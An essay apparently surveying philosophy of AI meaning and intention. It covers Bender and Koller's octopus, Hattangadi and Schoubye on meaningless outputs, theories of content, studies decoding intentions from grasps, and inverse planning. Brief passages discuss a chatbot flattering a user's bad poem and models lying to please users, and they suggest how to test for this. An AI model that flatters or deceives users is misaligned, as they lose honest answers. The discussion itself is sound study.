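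Searle grants from the start that the program would pass a test of behaviour, so no such test could bear on the premise about syntax. He accepts that a man-made machine could think if it had the causal powers of a brain. The one question he leaves to experiment is whether other materials could have those powers, which he compares to asking whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But biologists can measure what photosynthesis produces, and Searle names no comparable product of understanding that an experimenter could look for in a chip.

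### The octopus on the line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, direct their argument at language models in particular (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They claim that a system trained only on form, meaning the words themselves, has no way even in principle to learn meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, meaning is the relation between a linguistic form and a communicative intent, which is whatever the speaker is trying to get across. They write this as

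$M \subseteq E \times I$

where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents. The relation $M$ consists of pairs, such as the shout "door!" and the wish that somebody would open the door. To understand an expression is to pair it with the right intent. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents.
2. A system cannot learn a relation if its training gives it access to only one side.
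3. The training of a language model gives it only expressions.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people send each other messages along a cable, and a hyper-intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen anything the two people write about, but it gets very good at detecting patterns in their messages. Eventually it grows lonely and starts answering one of them, posing as the other. Its replies are good enough until that person reports a bear attack and asks how to fight the animal off with some sticks. The octopus knows which words tend to follow "bear" and "stick", but it has no idea what either thing is, so it can't give useful advice.

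Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, ask what would happen if the octopus had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable and read all its traffic for twenty years. They suggest it might then describe bears and sticks accurately and offer sensible advice, though it still couldn't recognise a bear if it met one. As they suggested, current language models readily give advice about bears and sticks, but this is no longer a clean test because Bender and Koller's paper is probably in the training text.

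Sahlgren and Carlsson mainly object that the critics treat understanding as one thing. If three people were told to do a backflip and land in a split, one could write a good essay about the move, another could point out an acrobat doing it, and the third could try it, and each would understand the instruction in some way. Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish the structural understanding needed to use words coherently, the referential understanding needed to match words to things, and the social understanding needed to interpret other people's intentions. Bender and Koller's definition mostly fits social understanding. Sahlgren and Carlsson say that, taken strictly, it would mean that a scripted chatbot that sorts callers' requests into a few categories of intent understands language better than a model that does nearly as well as people on reading comprehension. This objection seems unfair,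 because Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot covers only a tiny part of the relation between expressions and intents, and does so only because its designers supplied the intents.

The reply from convention is stronger. Sahlgren and Carlsson think that pragmatics, or what people convey by using words in a situation, is at least as conventional as the rest of language, even though it seems to depend most on reading minds. For example, people with their arms full shout "door!", other people open it, and writers describe such scenes. An intention also has to affect the words somehow, or nobody could communicate it, and a model can learn that effect from the words. This argument works better for familiar uses than for private ones. If two flatmates have agreed that "door!" means "the landlord is here", other people's writing won't reveal it, though a transcript of the flatmates' conversations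 might.

The argument therefore rests on the premise that a system needs access to both sides of the relation. This premise is too strong as stated, because text contains evidence about the intentions behind it. Bender and Koller could instead make the narrower claim that text connects expressions only with other expressions. An experimenter can gather evidence on this by recording what speakers intended, giving a model only their words and measuring how often it picks the right intent. There are also formal results on what a learner could recover from text under stated assumptions. If the model did well, Bender and Koller could still say that it had found a substitute for the relation, but they would then need to explain what the relation adds beyond the substitute.

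The premise that training supplies only expressions is also dated. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, so their argument does not cover a model that also learns from photographs or film. Unlike Searle, they regard such training as promising.

Sahlgren and Carlsson say that once a system behaves in a complex enough way, the question whether it "truly" understands becomes redundant. They imagine a robot doorman that sees a resident struggling with boxes, hears "door!" and opens it. Saying that the robot understood is the easiest way to explain what it did. Searle would agree that people would talk this way but deny that this shows the robot understood. Sahlgren and Carlsson do concede that a language model has no will or intent of its own, and that the person who prompts it typically supplies the intent.

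### Words that mean nothing

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that:

1. Words produced on a particular occasion have a literal meaning only if whoever produced them had certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Large language models cannot plausibly have these.
3. Therefore their outputs have no literal meaning.

Their leading example is a woman called Sita who notices something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means the equipment. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If they are right, Sita's intention fixed the meaning of "bat" even though all her listeners thought she meant the equipment.

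A speaker's intentions determine more than the sense of an ambiguous word. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 cm if the speaker is comparing him with boys his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker has to settle on one of them before her words mean anything. But she can't settle on just any language. Sita can't use "boot" to mean part of a car among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to think that anyone would understand.

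Nobody consciously goes through all this before speaking, so Hattangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention to talk about the animal is just the fact that a thought containing the first concept explains her words. This modest notion of intention makes it easy to accept that meaning needs intentions, but harder to show that a language model has none, since a model also has internal states that explain its words. The argument then depends mostly on the premise that models lack such intentions.

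Hattangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for this claim. A model divides text into tokens, which need not match meaningful units, and it starts from the same list of numbers for "bat" whichever sort of bat the writer meant. It is trained only to predict tokens, and it picks each one partly at random. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls which train goes there, and she expresses that belief however she words her directions. They argue that a model has no such belief to keep its answers consistent, so it may contradict itself from one occasion to the next.

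The point about "bat" holds only for the numbers a model starts with. As attention brings in the surrounding words, the activations for "bat" become different in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Hattangadi and Schoubye also say that any set of such numbers allows many interpretations. But so does a pattern of firing neurons in Sita's head, and they would need to explain what makes that pattern a thought about an animal in a way that doesn't also apply to the network.

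Under their account, an implicit intention would be a state that distinguishes the two kinds of bat and explains which words come next, so experimenters can look for one. If a causal intervention on that state changed the rest of the text as predicted, the model would have something close to an implicit intention. Experiments on intention-like states follow this pattern. The premise that meaning needs intentions is harder to test by experiment. A survey could show whether most people think that Sita spoke falsely, but it would concern a human speaker, and the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever warn against assuming that theories of meaning built for people apply to machines.

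#### Borrowing meaning from the community

People often use names for things they know almost nothing about. Hattangadi and Schoubye discuss an example adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats it to her teacher. In fact Gödel proved it, and Lucy has no other beliefs about Peano. She has still said something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model can refer to Peano in the same way, since its training text came from the same community.

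Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a reference takes an intention to borrow it. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. They add that deferring to the community can't settle which kind of bat a speaker means, because the community uses the word for both. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated the point about borrowing. They think the required intention would be little more than an intention to belong to the linguistic community, and that nobody has a clear argument that a model couldn't have it.

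Cappelen and Dever do not require an intention. They propose that a name can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information a system received about it in training. Hattangadi and Schoubye object that a chatbot telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score might then be referring to a famous boxer. This is a fair objection to a rule that counts only training, but it would be weaker if the rule also counted the conversation, where the customer supplies the name.

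#### Meaning from conceptual role

Another objection starts from the theory that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. The simplest example is "and". A person may infer "A and B" from the two statements A and B, and may infer either statement from "A and B". If a model's outputs follow these rules, perhaps its "and" means the same as everyone else's.

Hattangadi and Schoubye grant both the theory and the claim about the model for the sake of argument. They point out that an AND gate in an electronic circuit follows the same pattern, since its output is on only when both its inputs are on, yet nobody thinks the gate is making statements. On their view, the pattern amounts to "and" only if it joins propositions, and they have already argued that a model's outputs don't express any. Their answer therefore depends on the claim that models lack the necessary attitudes. A defender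 of conceptual roles could reply that statements get their content from the roles of thousands of words together, not from the role of "and" alone.

#### Why the outputs are still useful

Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from language models. They compare a model's output to a trail that an ant leaves in the sand and that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window." The ant has said nothing, but anyone who finds the trail will read it as English. They call this ersatz meaning, because the reader is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because that is the only reading that answers the question and the one likely to teach the reader something true.

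An ant, however, would need extraordinary luck to produce even one relevant sentence, whereas a chatbot produces them routinely. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald explain this by comparing language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, although the copier has no intentions, and a model's output might similarly derive its meaning from the text it was trained on. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy keeps its meaning because the copier preserves what Carson wrote, and that a model doesn't preserve its sources that way.

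Lederman and Mahowald also hold that a model is sensitive to whether people can understand a text, and they propose to test this by asking whether its outputs would change if what people could understand changed. Hattangadi and Schoubye apply the test and get the opposite answer. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and suppose that its texts have the same statistics as English texts. A model trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that it isn't sensitive to whether people can understand what it writes. But a photocopier would also fail this test, since it would make the same marks whether the book was in English or English*, and Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that its copies have meaning. It is also unclear whether two such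 communities could exist, since people write about what happens around them. If "rain" meant sunshine in English*, the meanings of "umbrella", "wet" and most other words would have to change too.

Even if Hattangadi and Schoubye are right about literal meaning, their conclusion does not support the claim that a network's outputs leave people as uncertain as before. They hold that treating the outputs as meaningful often gives people true beliefs. Suppose a Canadian receives the message "There is something in the boot" from a British friend and asks a language model about it. On Hattangadi and Schoubye's view, the model's reply means nothing, but if it leads the Canadian to look in the back of the car instead of the shoe cupboard, it has reduced the uncertainty about what the friend meant.

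## The case that training can give networks contents and goals

Some hold that training can give a network's internal states contents of their own, whereas Hattangadi and Schoubye hold that people supply whatever meaning a network's words seem to have. Defenders of the first view ask what makes any physical state, in a brain or a machine, about one thing rather than another.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) introduces the problem with a story. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. She wonders what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness and not just a number. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 connections, which doesn't answer her question. It also tells her that training brought the network's outputs into line with the scores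 that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different examples, the same starting network might have learned to judge people's politics or guess their favourite films. When Lucie points to a neuron in the middle whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number means, the bank insists that it means nothing by itself.

Philosophers have several theories of what determines the content of a state, and most are older than deep learning. The theories below would explain Lucie's score in different ways, but none of them requires a biological brain.

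### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. One of their examples is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them bigger than a house for very large parcels. Nobody who knows the word has considered every possible stamp, so a link to the objects can't fix its meaning. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards became a way of paying, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp depends on the concept of payment.

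Reference is then only one part of a word's role, and some words have meaning without referring to anything. People can think about a perpetual motion machine even though none can exist. Bender and Koller's octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, but Piantadosi and Hill compare it to people who don't know that water is H₂O. Those people can't identify water by its chemical composition, but their word "water" still means something.

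If this is right, researchers can't tell what a network means from its architecture, training data or training task alone, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill think that training on text can produce the right relations because human concepts generated the text, much as someone could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them. They also cite a result that a record of one changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a physical system that varies in several dimensions. That result may not apply to text, because the mathematics typically assumes a system that follows fixed laws, and it isn't obvious that writers do.

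Piantadosi and Hill extend the argument to intentions. In one sense, a speaker has an intention if their words come from an internal representation of meaning, and Piantadosi and Hill think language models satisfy this. This sense is close to the implicit intention that Hattangadi and Schoubye require of Sita when she says "bat". In another sense, an intention involves planning what an utterance will achieve. They think large models probably do some of this planning implicitly, but in 2022 this was mostly conjecture.

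The main weakness of the theory is that different things can stand in the same relations. Three internal states in a fixed order could represent three sisters by age or three stones by weight. For this reason, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) accept in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that structure alone may not determine what a state refers to. Adding relations helps, since sisters have birthdays and stones don't, but it is unclear whether this would always leave only one candidate. Piantadosi and Hill also concede that language models lack knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words, which matters a great deal for the cup example.

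### What a state tracks

Causal and informational theories explain mental content much as we explain why thermometer readings carry information about temperature, which is that they vary with it. In the strict version that Goldstein and Levinstein attribute to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability.

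In the invented figures for the cups, the probability that the person would drink rose from 0.5 to 0.8 when the hand gripped the handle. Suppose that one of a network's activations is high whenever the hand is on the handle. By the looser standard, but not by Dretske's, that activation carries the information that the person will drink.

Tracking alone makes it hard to explain mistakes. A network might have a state that responds to zebras and also to mules painted with stripes. If the state is about whatever sets it off, it is about zebras-or-painted-mules, so it is never wrong when it responds to a painted mule. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that painted mules set off the concept only because zebras do, and not the other way round. Researchers could test something similar in a network by retraining it without zebras. The response to painted mules should then disappear too.

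Language models raise another difficulty because, unless they also learn from images, they learn about cats only from text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's activations, so a long causal chain connects the two. They add that a state need not be an effect of what it represents. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. These replies connect the activation to cats, but the same causal chain also runs through the word "cat" and writers' beliefs about cats, so the theory still has to explain why the activation represents the animal.

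Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of their causal history. They think content depends on a system's connections with the outside world. But they also think existing theories of this kind fit human beings too closely, so philosophers need to make them more abstract.

### What training selected a state to do

Teleosemantic theories explain how a state can be mistaken by appealing to its function. A state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and in animals that function comes from natural selection. Toads, for example, have a visual state that fires in response to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured this state because toads that had it caught more flies. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that the state represents small, dark, moving objects, so the toad makes a mistake if the state fires at anything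 else.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can do for a network what natural selection did for the toad. If a state helps reduce the loss by tracking zebras, it has the function of tracking zebras, and a response to a painted mule is an error. Natural selection works on random mutations, whereas a training program moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The two authors don't think this difference matters, because both processes provide a standard of success.

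Teleosemantics partly supports the critics of labels. If a network only has to label clips "grasping a cup", distinguishing people who grasp the cup to drink from people who grasp it to clear the table doesn't improve its performance. None of its states therefore has the function of tracking the purpose, even if a probe can predict the purpose from them. A network trained to predict the next event could have a state with that function, because the purpose helps predict what happens next.

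Next-token training rewards a model only for predicting the right token, and critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" conclude that the models don't represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a means to predicting the text. For instance, some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. Similarly, natural selection favours survival and reproduction, but a heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helps an organism survive and reproduce.

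Later training changes what counts as success. Goldstein and Levinstein cite *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), in which Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training on people's ratings helps ground the meaning of a model's text through the goal of pleasing the user. But a false answer can please someone who can't check it, so the ratings connect the text to the facts only as far as the raters know them.

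The theory's main weakness is that a history of selection often fails to settle exactly what a state is for. SmartCredit learned from the scores of human assessors. Suppose the assessors unfairly marked down everyone from one neighbourhood, and the network does the same. If its function is to reproduce the assessors' judgements, it has succeeded, but if its function is to track creditworthiness, it has made a mistake. The training examples don't determine which function it has. Engineers could train another network on whether people repaid their loans, but this would change the function without settling what the original one was.

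Teleosemantics also has the odd consequence that if someone typed in weights at random and happened to produce an exact copy of SmartCredit, the copy's scores wouldn't be about anybody, even though they would match the original's for every applicant.

### Beliefs and goals that predict behaviour

Taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance towards something means treating it as having beliefs and goals. On his view, it has them if treating it this way explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. As Goldstein and Levinstein put it, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote them. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella out under a clear sky probably believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. The belief alone wouldn't predict that she takes the umbrella, because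 someone who enjoyed getting wet would leave it at home.

Networks can meet this condition whatever their activations represent. Coding agents are language models that can write files and run programs. They break a task into steps, test the result and try something else if it fails. An observer who knows none of an agent's weights can still predict that it will change the code when the tests fail, by assuming that it wants them to pass.

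Dennett's view seems to make beliefs too easy to acquire, since someone could say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is colder. Under Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real, which Freeborn (2026) sets out in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a description of the pattern must be shorter than a full list of the data and must predict better than chance. The thermostat's "desire" passes, but it adds nothing to the plainer description that the heating comes on below 20 degrees. Describing a coding agent without mentioning goals would require covering an enormous number of situations one by one, so attributing goals is more useful for the agent than for the thermostat.

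If a chatbot praises a user's bad poem, it may want to please the user or it may believe the poem is good, and either description predicts the praise. An experimenter could test between them by presenting the poem as the work of the user's rival and seeing whether the praise continues. If no such test could separate the two descriptions, then on Dennett's view there would probably be no fact about which was correct.

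### Representations without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the conditions that these theories set for beliefs, desires and intentions, without choosing among the theories. They divide the conditions into internal representations and dispositions to act. They focus on theories that explain representation by physical processes, because it is hard to say whether a machine could satisfy a theory that makes representation basic or derives it from conscious experience. They therefore leave unanswered the version of Searle's objection that depends on consciousness.

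They set five conditions for representation. A model's internal states should carry information about the world, affect what it does, work together in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They conclude from experiments, including ones on a board game, colour words and geography, that there is strong evidence language models meet all five.

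Goldstein and Levinstein also report failures. For instance, models about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, could not solve simple variants of a logic puzzle about what other people know. They suggest that in such cases the representations may exist but be extremely complex and sensitive to context. This may be true, but unless someone says in advance how sensitive the representations can be, the same reply could excuse any failure.

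Goldstein and Levinstein are much more tentative about action. Even a system that represents a great deal might behave too erratically to count as wanting anything. Most language models only produce text, but they don't think this rules out desires, since a person who could act only through text could still have them. Coding agents seem to provide better evidence of goals, but users set those goals, and they add that each session starts without any memory of earlier ones. Neither point seems decisive, since a waiter who brings soup because a customer ordered it still intends to bring it, and a person with severe amnesia can intend to finish making a pot of tea.

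The philosopher Grace Helton's account of belief raises another doubt. She argues that people believe something only if they can give it up when faced with strong evidence against it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it may seem unable to revise its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that its activations change as it takes in new evidence during a conversation. It could therefore have beliefs that it revises within the conversation and loses afterwards.

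They consider instability the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as serving a single goal. They suggest that each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Alternatively, the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its inconsistent answers may be lies. A model that aims to please should change its answer when the user obviously hopes for a different one, but not when the user adds a comma.

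Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They expect philosophers who define beliefs by their internal role to settle it more easily than followers of Dennett, because researchers can inspect every activation in a model.

### What the theories ask of experiments

Suppose a network processes clips of people picking up cups, and someone claims that one of its internal states represents an intention to drink. The theories differ on what evidence would support this claim.

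| Theory | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role | The state is related to states for thirst, cups and water much as those concepts are related in people | Its relations fit some other purpose equally well |
| Informational | A probe can use the state to predict who will drink | The state is equally common whether or not people go on to drink |
| Teleosemantic | The state developed in training because tracking drinkers reduced the loss | Telling drinkers from others would not have reduced the loss |
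| Intentional stance | Treating the network as believing that the person wants a drink predicts its output in new scenes, such as one with an empty cup | "It responds to handles" predicts the output just as well |

Goldstein and Levinstein require that a representation affect behaviour, and testing this needs a causal intervention. If an experimenter strengthens the state while keeping the clip the same, the network should become more confident that the cup will go to the person's lips.

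To look for evidence that a network has a goal of its own, an experimenter could block one way of reaching the supposed goal and see whether the network finds another. For example, a coding agent whose goal is to make a program work should look for a substitute if a tool it needs is missing.

### Success at hard tasks and failure at easy ones

A critic might accept some of these theories and still point to networks' mistakes. The best systems outperform people at some difficult tasks and fail at others that people find easy, a pattern known as the "jagged frontier". Freeborn observes that some people take the successes as proof that the systems understand, while others take the failures as proof that they understand nothing.

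Both reactions treat understanding as all or nothing, whereas Freeborn defines it as a matter of degree. A system understands a property of something, such as the shape of a planet's orbit, insofar as it contains an adequate model that tracks the property without memorising it. Stable links must connect the model to the thing itself, and the system must be able to use the model to work out the property. To separate learning from memorising, Freeborn compares lengths of description. A hypothesis $H$ compresses the data $D$ only if

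$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, $L(D \mid H)$ the number needed for whatever it leaves unexplained, and $L(D)$ the number needed to list the data outright.

Following earlier research, Freeborn trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and a table of all the answers would take about 87,000 bits, while the rule fits in a sentence. The network saw 60% of the pairs in training. It soon got nearly all of these right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the training answers. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. The training penalised large weights, which favours simple solutions, and without this penalty the network would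 have gone on memorising.

Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that networks often do not learn such a rule. They learn real regularities, but each is reliable only in its own area. Training improves a network in small steps, so it tends to find a patchwork of partial solutions first, and once the loss is low, further training does little to replace them. In another experiment, a network fitted curves to the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of Mars's positions in the sky. It reproduced the observations but had no model of an orbit in space. Freeborn built an elliptical orbit into another version, which estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, at about 0.096. That is close to the modern figure of about 0.093, but this version did not have to discover that the orbit was an ellipse.

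People's understanding is often patchy too. A physicist can catch a ball without doing calculations, but would probably miss it under the moon's weaker gravity. One failure therefore doesn't show that a system understands nothing, though some failures are stronger evidence against understanding than others. Freeborn proposes changing details that shouldn't affect the answer and checking that the answer stays the same. Suppose a network seems to infer people's purposes from how they hold a cup. If a new tablecloth changes its answers, it was relying on the tablecloth, and its earlier successes are poor evidence that it understood the grip. If it fails only when the cups have no handles, it may still have understood the grips it got right.

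Freeborn's experiments use small networks, and he thinks language models need separate treatment because understanding language is a different achievement from understanding the world. People can also misjudge which tasks are easy for a language model. If a mathematician couldn't count the letters in a word, we would doubt her proofs, because people learn to count long before they learn to prove theorems. The same mistake would be much weaker evidence against a language model's proofs, because the model receives tokens instead of single letters.

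## Can a person's intention be recovered from observed behaviour?

A network can recover a person's purpose from observed behaviour only if that behaviour contains evidence of the purpose. Several researchers have doubted that movements contain such evidence. A woman who raises her hand in the street may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp, and a man in a white coat who holds a scalpel to someone's chest may be a surgeon or a murderer.

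### Evidence in the movement itself

On average, people move differently when they have different purposes. *The visible face of intention* (Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which people handled the same object for different reasons. People reaching for a disk slowed down for longer if they were going to fit it carefully into place than if they were going to throw it. When people grasped a bottle to pour from it, they straightened their middle and ring fingers more than when they meant to move it, throw it or pass it to someone. But an average difference may be too small to reveal the purpose of a single movement.

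Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, measured how much a single grasp reveals about a person's intention. They asked 17 people to reach for a glass bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. Nine infrared cameras tracked 20 reflective markers on each person's hand. The researchers calculated 16 features, such as the height of the wrist and the gap between thumb and index finger, at ten points during the reach. They ignored everything after the bottle left the table. They then fitted a simple classifier, which uses the weighted sum of the features that best separates the two purposes. It was right 92.3% of the time on cases left out of the fitting.

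If the classifier mistook drinking for pouring as often as the reverse, its answers would remove about 0.61 bits of an observer's initial 1 bit of uncertainty about the purpose.

People did much worse with films of the same grasps. Each clip stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, and viewers had to say whether the person was going to drink or pour. Eighteen viewers saw the 100 most typical grasps. Given one clip of each kind, they would have picked out the drinker about 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When a new group watched all 256 grasps from the same half of the recordings, only 51.9% of their answers were right, indistinguishable from guessing. Cavallo and colleagues also built a model of the cues that viewers relied on, such as a low wrist late in the reach, which they took as a sign of pouring. The researchers used this model to select 100 grasps that viewers should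 find easy from the other half of the recordings, and a third group got 67.7% of these right.

Koul, Cavallo and colleagues (2018) showed 90 grasps, selected in the same way, to people in a brain scanner (*Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*). The viewers identified the purpose correctly 73% to 74% of the time, although they answered only after watching five clips in a row with the same purpose. A classifier using activity in one region of the viewers' brains distinguished the two purposes 78% of the time. The differences between grasps therefore affect viewers, at least when a researcher has chosen grasps in which those differences are conspicuous.

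Intentions are harder to recover from ordinary scenes. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, filmed four actors from about where someone would sit across a dinner table. The actors reached for one of four cups, either to drink from it or to put it somewhere else, and wore hats so that their eyes didn't reveal where they were about to put it. In the first experiment, 30 viewers had a median score of 50.8% at telling the two intentions apart. The data were about twice as likely if viewers did better than chance than if they didn't, which Rutkowska and colleagues call anecdotal evidence. They preregistered the second experiment, in which 49 usable participants averaged 46.9%. Those data were about 25 times as likely if viewers did no better than chance.

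The viewers' average of 46.9% is far enough below 50% that luck is an unlikely explanation. They may have noticed a real difference between the clips and interpreted it backwards. With only 64 clips, the result could also be due to which ones the researchers happened to film. The researchers didn't measure the movements, so they can't say whether the clips lacked information about the purpose or the viewers failed to use it.

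The classifier's result matters more than the viewers' results for the claim that networks cannot recover intentions. The classifier was trained on examples labelled with the purpose that the experimenters had assigned, and it used information that people mostly missed. Learning from labels therefore does not prevent a system from recovering a purpose, even a system much simpler than a deep network. However, the classifier only had to distinguish between two purposes at one table, and it had exact positions for every marker on the hand. A new bottle, a different table or an ordinary film would have been a harder test.

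### Working backwards from actions to goals

People seldom have to judge a purpose from a hand alone. They also see where someone is heading, what is in the way and what else that person could have done. Inverse planning makes use of these facts. It treats a person as a planner who usually, though not always, chooses actions that serve their goal. The psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used it in 2009 as a model of how people understand each other's actions. It has four steps:

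1. List the possible goals, and give each a probability before seeing any action.
2. For each goal, work out how good each available action would be.
3. Turn these values into the probability that someone with that goal would take each action.
4. Observe what the person does, and raise the probability of the goals that made it likely.

The third step commonly uses the rule

$P(a \mid g) = \dfrac{e^{\beta V(a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta V(a',g)}}$

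where $V(a,g)$ is the value of action $a$ to someone with goal $g$, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the better action. If $\beta$ is 0, they choose at random, and if it is large, they almost always choose the best one.

Suppose a woman stands in the middle of a corridor, five steps from door A on her left and five steps from door B on her right. An observer thinks that she is equally likely to want either. Let the value of a step be minus the distance that she would still have to go, and let $\beta$ be 1. If she wants A, a step to the left leaves four steps and has a value of −4, while a step to the right leaves six and has a value of −6. The probability that she steps left is then

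$P(\text{left} \mid A) = \dfrac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4} + e^{-6}} \approx 0.88.$

If she wants B, the probability that she steps left is 0.12. So if she does step left, the probability that she wants A becomes

$P(A \mid \text{left}) = \dfrac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88.$

After a second step to the left, the probability is $0.88^2 / (0.88^2 + 0.12^2)$, or about 0.98. The observer's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits after the first step and 0.13 bits after the second.

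The same calculation works in places the observer has never seen. If a wall blocks the direct way to A and the only way round it begins on the right, a step to the right becomes more valuable to someone who wants A, so the observer will treat it as evidence of that goal. A system that had learned only that people who step left end up at A would misinterpret the step. Inverse planning could also handle the earlier case of the empty cup, because its predictions start from the goal.

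But someone has to supply the list of goals and the values. This is easy for a corridor but very hard for a kitchen, where far more situations are possible.

### What behaviour leaves open

The calculation also assumed that $\beta$ was 1. Suppose the woman instead wants to reach B but has a $\beta$ of −1, so that she tends to choose the worse action for her goal. A step to the left has a value of −6 and a step to the right has a value of −4. Multiplying by −1 gives 6 and 4, so the probability that she steps left is $e^6/(e^6 + e^4)$, which is again 0.88. She behaves exactly like someone who wants to reach A and has a $\beta$ of 1.

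In a corridor, every step towards one door is a step away from the other, so moving her to a building with a different layout might distinguish the two descriptions. It would not distinguish wanting to be near A, with a $\beta$ of 1, from wanting to be as far from A as possible, with a $\beta$ of −1, because the rule depends only on the product $\beta V$, which stays the same when the signs of both $\beta$ and $V$ are reversed.

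In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which scores how much the agent wants to take each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Even if the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, and so can predict everything the agent will do, any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

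They pick out three odd combinations that always fit:

- The agent is perfectly rational and wanted to do exactly what it did at every moment.
- The agent wanted to avoid everything it did, and always chooses whatever it wants least.
- The agent wants nothing, and would have done the same whatever it wanted.

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the odd combinations of planner and reward are about as simple as any explanation can be, because each adds only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a person is longer. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate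 than for wine, so a full account would have to specify its strength in each case. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes hardly any extra code, so simplicity can't distinguish what people want from its opposite.

The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, rather than prove, that a realistic account is much longer, since nobody has a precise definition of "realistic". The sign reversal doesn't depend on that conjecture.

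Extra assumptions can remove the ambiguity. In the corridor, the observer need only assume that the woman wants one of the two doors and that $\beta$ is positive, so she is more likely to do what serves her goal than what frustrates it. A step to the left is then evidence for A. The strength of this evidence depends on the value of $\beta$ the observer assumes. If $\beta$ is 0.1, one step to the left raises the probability of A only to 0.55.

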